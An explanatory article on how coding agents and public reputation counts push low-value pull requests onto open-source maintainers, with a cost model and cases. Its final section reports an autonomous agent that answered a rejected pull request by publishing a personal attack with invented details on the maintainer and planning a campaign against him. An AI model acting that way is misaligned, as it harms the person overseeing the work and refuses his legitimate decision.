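# Coding agents, reputation metrics and the costs to open-source maintainers

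## How open-source projects accept outside work

Anyone may read, use, change and share the source code of open-source software. A typical project has a few maintainers, who can accept or refuse changes to the code, and a larger number of outsiders who report faults and propose fixes. Most projects will consider a fix from a stranger. Since about 2025, many more of these proposed fixes have come from coding agents, AI systems that can read a project's code, change it, run tools and submit the result with little or no human help. An agent can produce a submission in minutes, but a maintainer, often unpaid, still has to work out whether it is any good.

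In a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, now two years old, 60% were unpaid, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 44% of respondents were unpaid hobbyists who would have liked some pay, and 16% were unpaid and preferred it that way. It also reports that 24% maintained software as an explicit part of a salaried job, and 25% had some income from donation programmes. The answers overlap, probably because people who receive small sums still think of themselves as unpaid.

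### From issue to merge

Much of this work happens on GitHub, a website that stores projects' code and a record of every change. For example, a user of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, might find that it draws the legend on top of the data. GitHub's *About pull requests* and Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* together describe the steps from finding such a bug to fixing it.

1. The user opens an issue, a public note describing the fault. Maintainers and experienced volunteers check the report, label it and link it to related ones.
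2. Someone who wants to fix the fault, perhaps the same user, makes a fork: a personal copy of the whole project. Matplotlib does not generally assign issues to people. Whoever opens a pull request first has claimed the job.
3. The contributor edits the code in the fork and opens a pull request, a proposal to bring those edits into the original project. Matplotlib's form asks why the change is necessary, what problem it solves and whether the author used AI.
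4. Computers run the project's automated tests on the proposed change. A pass means that the change broke nothing the tests cover. It leaves open whether this is the right fix, or one the project wants.
5. A maintainer reads the changed lines, asks questions and requests revisions. The contributor answers and updates the pull request, sometimes over several rounds.
6. A maintainer merges the pull request, so that the change becomes part of the project, or closes it.

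A contributor spends time writing a change, and a maintainer then spends time and attention reviewing it, which is the submission's review cost. Rejecting a change can take as long as accepting it, because the maintainer has to understand it before deciding.

A contributor needs no permission to alter a fork, as GitHub's *Pull requests* explains. This arrangement is popular with open-source projects because strangers can work without coordinating with anyone in advance. Under the ordinary settings, however, maintainers can't turn work down until it has been submitted.

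In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) distinguish five roles of a pull request: it groups changes for integration, lets people review them, records the reasons for them, records who proposed and approved them, and gives outsiders a way to contribute. Project owners have also used newcomers' visible activity to decide who should be allowed to change the code directly. A newcomer's first pull request may therefore be a first step toward becoming a maintainer, and projects have made an effort to encourage such contributions.

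### Good first issues

Projects usually encourage newcomers with a "good first issue" label, which maintainers put on tasks suited to beginners. Matplotlib uses it for issues that are well documented, do not require deep knowledge of the library's internals and are not urgent. A maintainer could often fix such an issue in less time than it takes to coach a newcomer through it, but Matplotlib's maintainers leave them open in the hope that the people who do them will keep contributing.

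When an agent fixes a "good first issue", the project gets a fix it could easily have made itself but loses a task it was saving for a learner. In December 2025, Baeder (2025) added a ban on this to the rules of LLVM, a large project that makes compilers and related tools, remarking in *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* that such use "makes no sense". Matplotlib also closes AI-generated pull requests for these issues. The tasks suit agents for the same reasons they suit beginners. They are small, clearly described, and easy to find by searching for the label.

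The practice was already weakening before agents became common. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka et al., 2026) followed 37 popular GitHub projects from July 2021 to June 2025. The "good first issue" label appeared on 0.91% of issues before January 2024 and 0.63% afterwards. Newcomers kept taking up about 27% of the labelled issues, but the share of the resulting pull requests that projects merged fell from 61.9% in the year to June 2023 to 42.2% in the year to June 2025. Two of the projects that cut back on the label, the video downloader yt-dlp and the game engine Godot, were tightening their defences against spam at around the same time. The cause of the decline remains unclear, because the paper describes the link to AI as anecdotal and its "newcomers" include experienced programmers who were new only to that project.

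### Coding agents and the people who run them

Bots were opening pull requests long before language models could write code. *AIDev* (2026) describes these older bots as reacting to a fixed trigger, doing one narrow job and posting text from a template. A familiar kind proposes an upgrade when a library has a new version.

A coding agent starts from a task in ordinary language. It finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, then writes a summary and opens the pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that Devin, OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code can all do this on a user's behalf. Some agents also revise the code and post a reply when a maintainer comments during review. The operator is the person who sets up the agent, gives it its goal and runs it.

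With most of these tools, the operator is a developer who types a request, watches the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The agent stops working when the developer stops making requests. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, can keep working without new requests. The software framework connects a language model of the operator's choice to tools and accounts. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes it as an open-source agent tool that runs on the operator's own device and connects to messaging services. His installation could edit files, run commands and control a web browser.

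A timer makes OpenClaw "always-on". According to its *Heartbeat* page, the software sends the model a stored instruction to read a checklist file and follow it, every 30 minutes by default or every hour with some kinds of login. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software normally discards. Otherwise the agent starts work without a new message from the operator. This continues day and night unless the operator restricts the hours, and the operator can tell the agent to keep the checklist up to date itself. The documentation's examples are harmless chores such as scanning an inbox for urgent mail, but the checklist is plain text, so an operator could also write "find open issues and fix them".

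Several arrangements fall between a programmer asking a chatbot about an error message and an agent that starts on a timer, and public discussion tends to conflate them.

| Arrangement | Who picks the task | Who checks the change before submission |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the change and uses AI to understand the code | The person | The person |
| A person directs an agent and reads what it wrote | The person | The person |
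| A person submits an agent's work unread | The person | Nobody |
| An agent opens pull requests for tasks its operator gave it | The operator | Often nobody |
| An always-on agent pursues a standing goal | The agent | Nobody |

LLVM lets contributors use any tool they like, provided that they read and review the output before asking anyone else to, label substantial AI-generated content and can answer questions about their work. It bans agents that act "without human approval". Matplotlib is stricter and does not want people to use AI to solve problems they could not have solved themselves.

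It is hard to tell from a pull request which row of the table it belongs to. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that an agent may submit under its own account or its operator's. Some tools leave a trace, such as a branch name that begins with "codex/", but this doesn't show how closely anyone was supervising the tool. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that agents now open pull requests entirely on their own, but an agent's independence can be hard to confirm. Willison expressed doubts about how much the operator had directed an OpenClaw agent's quarrel with a Matplotlib maintainer, which became news in February 2026. A statistic about "agent-authored" pull requests can therefore include work from any row of the table except the first.

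### When writing a patch became cheap

In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (12 February 2026), Ashley Wolf, the company's director of open source programs, named the change after what happened on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Each September, many new university students joined Usenet, and the regulars taught them its customs. After 1993, commercial internet providers brought in newcomers all year round, and the regulars never caught up with teaching them.

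Wolf argues that the effort of contributing used to keep out people with no real interest in a project. When projects took changes by mailing list, a contributor had to subscribe, learn how the group worked, format the patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This didn't guarantee good code, and it kept out many other people too, so projects welcomed pull requests and good first issues, which lowered the barrier. Generative AI then removed most of the remaining effort. In Wolf's words, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

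Maintainers had relied on that effort as a signal. According to LLVM, before language models, maintainers would often review any change that came in, because posting one was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. A plausible patch was evidence that someone had spent time on the code. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, now close pull requests from people nobody has vouched for. In a policy that Treude and Baltes quote, they write that agents have "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. Backpressure is an engineering term for resistance that slows a flow before it overwhelms whatever is downstream.

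Wolf's post is weak evidence on its own, because it offers no measurements and GitHub sells a coding agent, but the projects' accounts agree with it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* records a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025, in a project that had previously managed without a formal rule against them. Data on newcomers also give the post some tentative support. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that the descriptions newcomers attached to their pull requests grew 57% longer over four years, with a jump in January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Merged and unmerged pull requests did not differ significantly in description length. A long description is not much evidence of a careful author now, and it may never have been.

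GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, described the problem publicly in February 2026, but the change had begun at least a year earlier and has continued since. GitHub counted more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026, a figure Treude and Baltes also cite. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, from May, reports nearly twice as many merged pull requests as a year earlier. Both figures include a lot of work that somebody wanted, so neither measures the burden of unwanted work. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) addresses that burden more directly, noting that in many cases the time needed for review has grown faster than the number of maintainers, but it gives no figures. GitHub has since given maintainers new controls over who may open pull requests and how many they may open.

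Maintainers call the worst of this material "AI slop". Projects have always received bad code, but *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) lists three features that set slop apart: it looks competent on the surface, it takes far less effort to make than to check, and anyone can mass-produce it. The surface competence causes much of the harm, because a maintainer can reject an obviously broken patch at a glance but has to read a plausible one.

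### Proxy goals, Goodhart's law and external costs

Three ideas from outside software help to explain why someone might send a project work it does not want.

A proxy goal is a measurable target that stands in for what somebody really wants. For example, a call centre manager wants customers' problems solved, but that is hard to measure, so the manager tells staff to finish as many calls per hour as they can.

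Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, call-centre staff who are judged by the number of calls they finish may learn to hang up on difficult customers. The number of finished calls then goes up, but the manager can no longer use it to judge how many problems the staff have solved.

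An external cost falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A pizza shop that pushes leaflets through every door on a street pays for the printing, but the residents have to pick the leaflets up and throw them away, so the shop has little reason to print fewer.

In open source, contributors can treat a count of merged pull requests as a proxy goal, and the work of review falls on maintainers. GitHub similarly says that the contributor may get the credit while the maintainer gets the burden. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking a little more until the resource runs out. The resource here is reviewers' attention, which was already scarce.

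Even an excellent pull request takes some of the maintainers' time, so that alone cannot be the objection. LLVM's test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. Its maintainers call the unreviewed output of a language model an "extractive contribution" because it leaves design and review work to other people. Motive is not part of the test. Wolf thinks most contributors act in good faith, and that learning, visibility and career benefits are neither new nor wrong as reasons to contribute. A maintainer usually cannot tell which motive lay behind a poor patch, and it takes just as long to read whatever the motive.

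## The public counts that stand for a developer's reputation

A reputation metric is a count or rank that others take as a sign of skill. Open-source contributors rely on these metrics to judge one another because they mostly meet online, as strangers. Knowing why people send poor patches can help reduce them. If people send patches to raise a public count, whoever publishes or rewards that count can change it.

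### What each metric counts

A GitHub profile shows a contribution graph, a calendar of the past year in which each day's square is greener the more the developer did. Commits (saved changes to code), pull requests and issues count as contributions, with some exceptions for work in forks. Hiring managers may look at this profile before a candidate's degrees or employment history, according to Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*. They cite eye-tracking experiments in which visitors to a profile focused on its counters, badges and statistics. A one-character change to a developer's own project can fill a square, and some people may invent their records. Moldon and colleagues excluded accounts with more than 100 impossible timestamps, such as dates before GitHub existed, partly because the owners might have manipulated their histories.

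A merged pull request in a well-known project is harder to get, because a maintainer has to accept it. GitHub displays contributors' pictures on the project's page and announces their contributions to their followers. The maintainer Neil Alexander (2026) writes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that recruiters often find and screen candidates this way, though he gives no figures. A corrected comma adds as much to the count of merged pull requests as a new feature does, so the easiest way to raise the count is to send correct, trivial fixes that maintainers can easily accept.

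GitHub users give a project a star to bookmark it or show appreciation, and the total appears on the project's page. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers use the total when choosing software and some investors use it when judging start-ups, although it is only moderately correlated with actual use. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, groups of users star one another's projects, and some companies give gifts in return for a star. GitHub's rules forbid all three practices.

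Badges are pictures that people collect for completing an activity. In 2024, Hacktoberfest, an annual October event that encourages open-source contributions, gave participants a digital badge that gained a level with each pull request a maintainer accepted, up to four (Hacktoberfest, 2024). Four trivial fixes were enough to complete it if maintainers accepted them.

Places in mentoring schemes are the most valuable of these rewards. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers a stipend to work on an open-source project under a mentor, and the projects choose among the applicants. Google's *How to avoid, identify, and quickly sort through AI generated contributor proposals* suggests asking each applicant for links to their one to three most meaningful contributions to the project. This is a sensible way to screen out people who submit a chatbot's proposal, but it also gives every applicant a reason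 to open a pull request, including the many who won't get a place.

In March 2026, Google Summer of Code's *GSoC Community Discussion* (2026) reported that one organisation had turned GitHub off for a few days because too many pull requests were arriving from people who had never introduced themselves. About 85 people joined the resulting call. Peter (2026), a participant, wrote in *GSoC Discussion on how to handle PR generated by AI and spam* that all of them complained of low-quality pull requests made with AI and none had yet received a good one. People without this problem had little reason to attend, and not every project was swamped. Kiwix (2026), which makes software for reading websites offline, had 64 applicants, down from around 85 the year before. It would consider only applicants who had submitted at least one pull request, and 42 of the 64 hadn't.

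### Chasing counts before coding agents

The best evidence that such counts change what developers do comes from 19 May 2016, when GitHub removed two numbers from every profile without warning: the owner's current streak of consecutive days with a contribution, and their longest streak ever. Moldon and colleagues reconstructed the daily records of 433,138 developers, each with at least 100 commits and a known location (a streak depends on the local time zone), and compared their behaviour before and after the change.

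Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks that lasted at least two weeks, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 went past 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to continue a streak, fell from 36% to 32%. The share of work done at weekends also fell over a year, by about a third of a percentage point for developers who had kept up a 20-day streak and by less for everyone else.

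Every user lost the counters on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and other things changed between 2016 and 2017. The researchers tried to rule out chance by repeating the analysis as if the removal had happened in other weeks. No earlier week in 2016 showed as large a fall in weekend work, though a few later ones came close. They did not measure the quality of the single daily contributions, and only speculate that they were not very productive. Still, people worked on days off to keep their streaks going, even though the counter carried no prize.

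Some developers kept count of their streaks without GitHub's help. The study identified about 1,600 people who had copied a template for a challenge to write code 100 days in a row. Many of them stopped almost exactly at day 100, and this continued after GitHub removed the counters.

When Hacktoberfest offered a small prize for pull requests, some participants gamed the count. The cloud company DigitalOcean began the event in 2014, with 676 participants, and sent a T-shirt to anyone who opened four pull requests in October. By 2020 it expected hundreds of thousands of people and was preparing to ship 70,000 shirts, according to DigitalOcean's *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020). That autumn a YouTube video showed viewers how to make a minimal pull request. Phoebe Quincy, who led the event for DigitalOcean, recalls in *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest* that thousands of people learned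 the trick. Some participants set up sham projects where friends sent one another pull requests and approved them, while others sent theirs to real projects.

One of those was the HTML standard, the specification for the language of web pages. Domenic, one of its maintainers, wrote that they had closed 11 spam pull requests that day and that more were arriving at about four an hour, before October had begun in his time zone. One pull request added the heading "Great Work" to the project's front page. A maintainer had to open each one, decide that it was spam, close it, label it, lock the discussion and report the sender, while GitHub notified the 485 people following the project. The maintainers had never agreed to take part, but the rules at the time let participants send pull requests to any public project. Labeling a pull request as spam only made its sender slightly less likely to get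 a shirt.

DigitalOcean changed the rules on 3 October 2020. From then on, a pull request counted only if a maintainer had labelled it as accepted for Hacktoberfest, or if the project had opted in and a maintainer had merged or approved it. According to DigitalOcean, fewer people took part the next year, and participating maintainers reported better contributions. That is what one would expect, since participants could no longer earn a shirt just because no maintainer had objected.

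The fix lasted about five years, until Hacktoberfest stopped rewarding pull requests altogether in 2026. Its *Common questions* (2026) gives the reason that it had become "easier than ever" to submit low-effort spam. MLH, the new organiser, says in *Hacktoberfest 2026* (2026) that maintainers had been burning out under box-ticking pull requests for years and that AI tools made this worse.

The numbers became much larger when money was on offer. In February 2024, the tea.xyz project, led by Max Howell, creator of the widely used package manager Homebrew, began a trial of a scheme to pay open-source developers in cryptocurrency tokens. The scheme ranked software packages by a score called teaRank, adapted from PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. A package gained rank when other packages depended on it. Owners registered a project by adding a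 small file, tea.yaml, that linked it to a cryptocurrency wallet.

People exploited this in two ways. The first was to claim somebody else's project by sending it a pull request that added the file with the sender's wallet in it. By 6 March there were 565 such pull requests, according to Gooding (2024), in *New tea.xyz Crypto Spam Targets Open Source Projects on GitHub*, and one developer's projects had received more than 100 in two days. Howell apologised to maintainers and promised to check that users were genuine contributors before giving them the file.

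The second way was to publish junk packages that depended on one another. On npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, almost 100,000 packages came to depend on one called random-job-selector, as heise online's *Open Source* reported. The security firm Phylum saw about 1,500 packages published on a normal business day at the start of 2024, and over 48,000 on 8 April. Phylum's researchers drew a random sample of 900 from the roughly 890,000 packages that had first appeared on npm since February, and checked each by hand for gibberish names, implausible dependencies and the tea.yaml file. They concluded that between 69% and 75% of the new packages, or more than 600,000, were tea spam, according to Veracode's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024). AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025) described another wave in the autumn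 of 2025 and called the packages self-replicating. Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, disputed reports of a "worm" and described the wave as the same kind of spam as before, meant to inflate the number of packages that depended on the spammers' own.

Nobody has to approve a package before it appears on npm, which probably helps explain why this count went up so fast. Nobody has to approve a GitHub star either. Hao He and colleagues searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, with each project getting at least 25 of the group's stars within 30 days. They found about six million suspected fake stars. In 18,617 projects, such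 stars made up more than half of a month's total and more than a tenth of the all-time total, and the researchers concluded that these projects had probably run a fake-star campaign. In July 2024, the worst month, these projects were one in six of those that gained 50 or more stars.

No outsider can prove that a given star is fake, so the researchers checked how many of the suspected projects had since disappeared from GitHub. Ninety percent had, against 5% of comparable projects, which suggests that the method works. Judging by their names, the deleted projects were mostly malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which suggests that most of the campaigns had little to do with anyone's career. Many of the surviving projects were AI and blockchain projects. The bought stars drew them a little extra attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

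He and colleagues also noticed that the accounts in these campaigns rarely opened issues or pull requests, which are much harder to fake. Their data end in December 2024, before coding agents had made pull requests much easier to fake.

### Cash for merged pull requests

Gittensor, part of the cryptocurrency network Bittensor, pays contributors in tokens for pull requests merged into selected open-source projects. Under its December 2025 rules, a contributor's GitHub account had to be at least 180 days old, and nobody could earn anything by merging their own work. The score for a change to one file was the number of lines changed raised to the power 0.75, multiplied by weights for the project and the programming language and by a bonus if the change resolved an issue.

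The exponent was meant to discourage padding. Ignoring the weights, a change of 16 lines scores 8 and a change of 256 lines scores 64, so sixteen times the code earns only eight times the reward. But splitting those 256 lines into sixteen changes of 16 lines scores 128 in total, twice as much as the single large change. The exponent therefore also rewards splitting work into smaller pull requests, each of which needs its own review. Gittensor countered this by penalizing contributors who had too many pull requests open at once.

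In January 2026 miners discovered sbt, the build tool that most Scala programmers use. Its volunteer maintainer described the results in *sbt and the miners of the wild west* (eed3si9n, 2026). Over one month, the project's busiest in more than ten years, 23 contributors opened 145 pull requests and the project merged 132, some of them the maintainer's own. By then Gittensor was scoring the structure of the code, so a change to comments alone earned nothing. Some miners were clearly skilled and resolved issues that had waited for years. Others sent code with no sign that they had run it. The maintainer suspected both groups were using AI.

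By April eed3si9n had withdrawn sbt from the scheme, for reasons given in *shutting down the goldmine* (2026). One pull request had a clear description and its own test, but the bug it claimed to fix no longer existed, so any plausible code would have appeared to work. Another miner, asked whether he had tried his fix by hand, supplied a log he had produced with a short script that imitated sbt's output. Miners could have only ten pull requests open at a time. This limit protected projects from unlimited submissions, but it also meant that miners lost out when reviews were slow, so they pestered the maintainer to review theirs quickly and free a slot.

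Notes on a fix to Gittensor's scoring code describe two loopholes: typo corrections earned points by mistake, and a miner could open an issue and then collect the bonus for solving it. The notes don't record how many people had used either. Similar problems occur outside cryptocurrency. Archestra's *Only Responsible AI* recounts that the software project, which offered contributors bounties, received 27 pull requests for a single issue, most of them from people who hadn't tried to test their code.

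Even so, sbt is a mixed case. The maintainer was grateful for many of the contributions and thought the money might make a difference to some of the miners, many of whom appeared to come from poorer countries. Gittensor paid for merged pull requests as a proxy for what people actually wanted, and it got a fair amount of that too. It did not pay for the work of reviewing them, which the maintainer, who had no interest in the tokens, called an externality.

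### How much is known about motive

There is much less evidence that people now use agents to fill out their CVs. Alexander's June 2026 account is one of the most detailed. A contributor who was new to the project and had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018 opened three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had made the changes and added itself as co-author. The corrections were right, but Alexander wondered why anyone would pick these out of all the known problems in the code, decided that the contributions "weren't about our project at all", and closed all three without comment.

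Alexander may well be right that the contributor wanted credit, but he never asked. A person returning to programming after seven years might start with typos out of caution, or might have told an agent to find anything to fix. Alexander couldn't tell what the instruction had been, or whether Claude had opened the pull requests itself. He attributes his broader suspicion to "the cynical part of me", and suspects that many of the AI-generated security reports he receives are also attempts to get credit.

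*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) has the widest collection of such accounts. It draws on 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 threads from a mailing list for open-source mentors, and sorts the relevant passages into six themes. Incentives, one of the six, accounted for 19 of the 205 passages (nine from Reddit, nine from blogs and one from the mailing list). One Reddit user wrote, "Markets are tough, so there's incentive to farm GitHub contributions for resumes." Another suspected that people were building up realistic profiles so they could later slip malicious code into projects.

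Nineteen passages are enough to show that the belief is common, but not how often it is true. The researchers found the blogs and Reddit threads by searching for phrases such as "low-quality contributions", which favours people with a complaint. The passages they quote on incentives come from observers. The mentors supplied 41 of the 77 passages about sheer volume but only one about incentives. Perhaps people who choose among applicants found the incentive too obvious to mention. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* relies on similar material. One comment it quotes, about people "trying to boost their profile" in a shrinking job market, was a prediction about what GitHub's AI features would lead to.

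Asking people directly doesn't always settle the matter either. For *Devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens* (April 2024), Sonatype asked a developer why he had published 13,995 npm packages. He replied, through a translator, that he had wanted to see whether a package with many dependencies would come first in search results, and that he had earned no rewards. All the packages contained a tea.yaml file. One sender of the spam that Gooding described said that adding the file was part of a job and that they didn't know what it was for. If that was true, the person who opened the pull request was not the one who stood to gain from it. This can also happen when an agent opens the pull request.

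Motive is best documented where people have signed up for a published reward, such as Gittensor's tokens or Hacktoberfest's T-shirts. Even there, it is clearer what was on offer than what any one participant wanted. For CVs, a test like the one with the streak counters, in which a reward is removed to see whether behaviour changes, would be more informative than further anecdotes. Hacktoberfest has now removed such a reward by dropping pull requests from its 2026 rewards. Comparing small pull requests from newcomers in October 2025 and October 2026 might show how many the prizes had prompted, if researchers could separate this effect from the general growth in agents' work over the same year.

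## How an agent pursues an open-ended contribution goal

An operator who wants more merged pull requests can tell a coding agent to pursue them. Each attempt takes the operator very little effort but may take a maintainer much more. The operator can therefore benefit from sending a project work that leaves people worse off overall.

### When one more submission pays

Let c be the operator's cost of making one submission, which for an agent is mostly the price of running the language model. The project accepts the submission with probability p. If it does, the operator gets something worth v, such as a better CV or a payment in tokens, and the project gets something worth b, such as a fixed bug. Reviewing the submission costs the maintainer r whether or not it is accepted. All four amounts are in dollars so that they can be compared, although most projects don't pay reviewers.

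On average, one submission leaves the operator better off by pv − c and the project better off by pb − r, where a negative number is a loss. It follows that:

- the operator gains by submitting whenever pv > c;
- the operator and the project together gain only if p(v + b) > c + r.

The operator's rule leaves out both the effort of reviewing a change and the benefit to the project. A self-interested operator therefore has no reason to care how useful a change is, except that maintainers are more likely to accept useful ones.

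In a hypothetical example, a merged pull request is worth $20 to the operator and $40 to the project. Each attempt costs the operator $0.50, each review takes $25 worth of a maintainer's time, and the project accepts one submission in 20. Over 100 submissions, the operator spends $50 and gets $100 worth of credit, a gain of $50. The project gets $200 worth of improvements but spends $2,500 worth of maintainers' time on reviews, a loss of $2,300.

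The result depends heavily on how many submissions the project accepts. With the other invented figures unchanged, 100 submissions produce these gains and losses:

| Share accepted | Operator | Project | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$10 | −$2,420 | −$2,430 |
| 5% | +$50 | −$2,300 | −$2,250 |
| 50% | +$950 | −$500 | +$450 |
| 80% | +$1,550 | +$700 | +$2,250 |

The operator breaks even when the project accepts 2.5% of submissions (c divided by v). The project breaks even at 62.5%, and the two combined break even at 42.5%. Between 2.5% and 42.5%, the operator gains less than the project loses.

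The gap used to be much smaller because writing a patch took work. If each attempt cost the operator $10 in effort instead of $0.50, the operator would need the project to accept half of the submissions to break even. For the operator and the project together to break even, the project would need to accept 58%. A selfish contributor and a considerate one would then have made nearly the same decisions about what to send. These figures illustrate Wolf's argument about effort.

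The rule simplifies a lot. It treats every review as equal effort, but a maintainer can close an obviously bad patch in seconds and may need days for a subtle one. It also assumes that a rejection has no consequences for the operator, which stops being true once a project blocks the account. Accepted changes can also do harm, in which case b is negative. An operator with good judgement could be in the bottom row of the table, as some of sbt's more skilled miners may have been.

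### What "open PRs" leaves out

An agent works from the operator's instruction and doesn't use this arithmetic unless somebody gives it the figures. If the instruction is "Find bugs, fix them and open PRs" (pull requests), the agent can check for itself that it has done all three by confirming that the tests pass and the pull request exists. The review comes later and takes up somebody else's time (r), which the instruction doesn't tell the agent to count.

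The instruction also leaves out p and v, since opening a pull request satisfies it whether or not anyone merges the change. An agent that followed it literally would continue even if the project accepted only 2% of its work, at which point the operator in the example would be losing money as well. "Get PRs merged" would be a somewhat better proxy goal because it would give the agent a reason to consider what maintainers accept, but it would still leave out the cost of failed attempts.

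An open-ended goal such as "open PRs" has no stopping point, unlike "fix this bug", which ends when the bug is gone. The hundredth pull request satisfies the goal as well as the first, and GitHub has no shortage of open issues. A person given the same instruction would eventually get tired, run out of free evenings or feel embarrassed about the rejections, but an agent can make its hundredth attempt about as easily as its first.

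By default, OpenClaw's timer starts the agent every half hour, or 48 times a day. If every start led to one pull request, then at the invented prices above the operator would spend $24 a day and maintainers would spend time worth $1,200. Many starts would produce nothing, but one start could produce several pull requests. An operator can add safeguards, such as setting a limit or telling the agent to wait for an answer before sending more, but has to think of doing so.

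### The operator's instructions to MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent with almost exactly this instruction made news. It used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and called itself MJ Rathbun. The name refers to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who described more than 1,000 species of crustaceans, according to Longterm Wiki.

Most of the evidence about the agent comes from Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer Matplotlib maintainer who closed its pull request. He published his first account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), on 12 February and followed it with three more posts. The last quotes a statement by the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously six days after the agent attacked Shambaugh online. The description of the setup that follows is the operator's version.

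The operator had told the agent to act as an "autonomous scientific coder". Shambaugh quotes its main instructions as "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs." The operator did not mention a limit on the number of pull requests or a need to check whether a project wanted them.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, with its own accounts, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) isolated from the operator's personal files. The operator told it to create scheduled tasks for almost everything and manage them itself. Through these tasks, it looked for projects, copied them, changed the code, opened pull requests, checked whether anyone had mentioned it and replied to issues. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This switching also makes it harder to tell which model wrote what.

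The operator also told the agent to set up a website and blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. This made the agent's reports to its operator public. When a maintainer rejected its work and the agent blogged about the maintainer, it was largely following this instruction, though the operator says nobody told it to write an attack.

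The operator rarely looked closely at the agent's work. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?" When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A maintainer who commented hoping to reach a person would have reached only the agent.

OpenClaw agents also read a file called SOUL.md, which describes in plain English the personality they should adopt. MJ Rathbun's file began, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The agent was to have strong opinions, work things out before asking for help, support free speech, not "stand down" when it was right, and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The file's only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information.

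Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. He found no jailbreaks, the elaborate tricks people often use to get around a model's safety training, and no instructions to harm anyone. But the file gave the agent several reasons to argue when a maintainer refused its work, and no reason to accept the decision. It didn't mention that maintainers have the right to reject work for reasons other than code quality.

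### Pull request 31132

Shambaugh noticed that Matplotlib could combine columns of numbers slightly faster by calling a different function in NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work. He wrote this up as issue 31130, with the solution and timings, and the project set it aside for a beginner as a "good first issue". He says writing it up took longer than making the change would have.

The agent made the change before anyone else did. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, lists its steps. The agent wrote a script to check when the substitution was safe, found three suitable places in the code, changed three files and opened pull request 31132. It claimed a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. That saves about seven millionths of a second each time the operation runs, but it doesn't mean that Matplotlib draws charts 36% faster.

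Shambaugh closed the pull request. According to the agent's post, he explained that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood the change, and Shambaugh considered the closure routine. Willison thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated, and noted that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which are associated with OpenClaw.

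The agent then used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's account and past work. It found at least seven merged pull requests in which he had improved performance, one of them by 25%. It used these to accuse him of hypocrisy for merging a 25% improvement and refusing a 36% one. The comparison ignored his stated reason for refusing, which was about who the task was for.

On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI, was insecure and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that the agent also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the article in a comment on the closed pull request. Willison quotes the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice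 is hurting matplotlib." The link in the agent's first comment was broken, so it deleted that comment and posted another.

*Two Hours of War* followed the same day. It called the first article a "counterattack" and listed "Fight back" among the lessons learned. Its next steps included appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers and recording future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". Only a few hours earlier, the agent had been working on making Matplotlib faster. The operator's instructions, as quoted, included nothing like this campaign.

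The agent later posted an apology, but it left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects. The operator says that when the agent reported the bad reception, they replied only "you should act more professional". The agent ran for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

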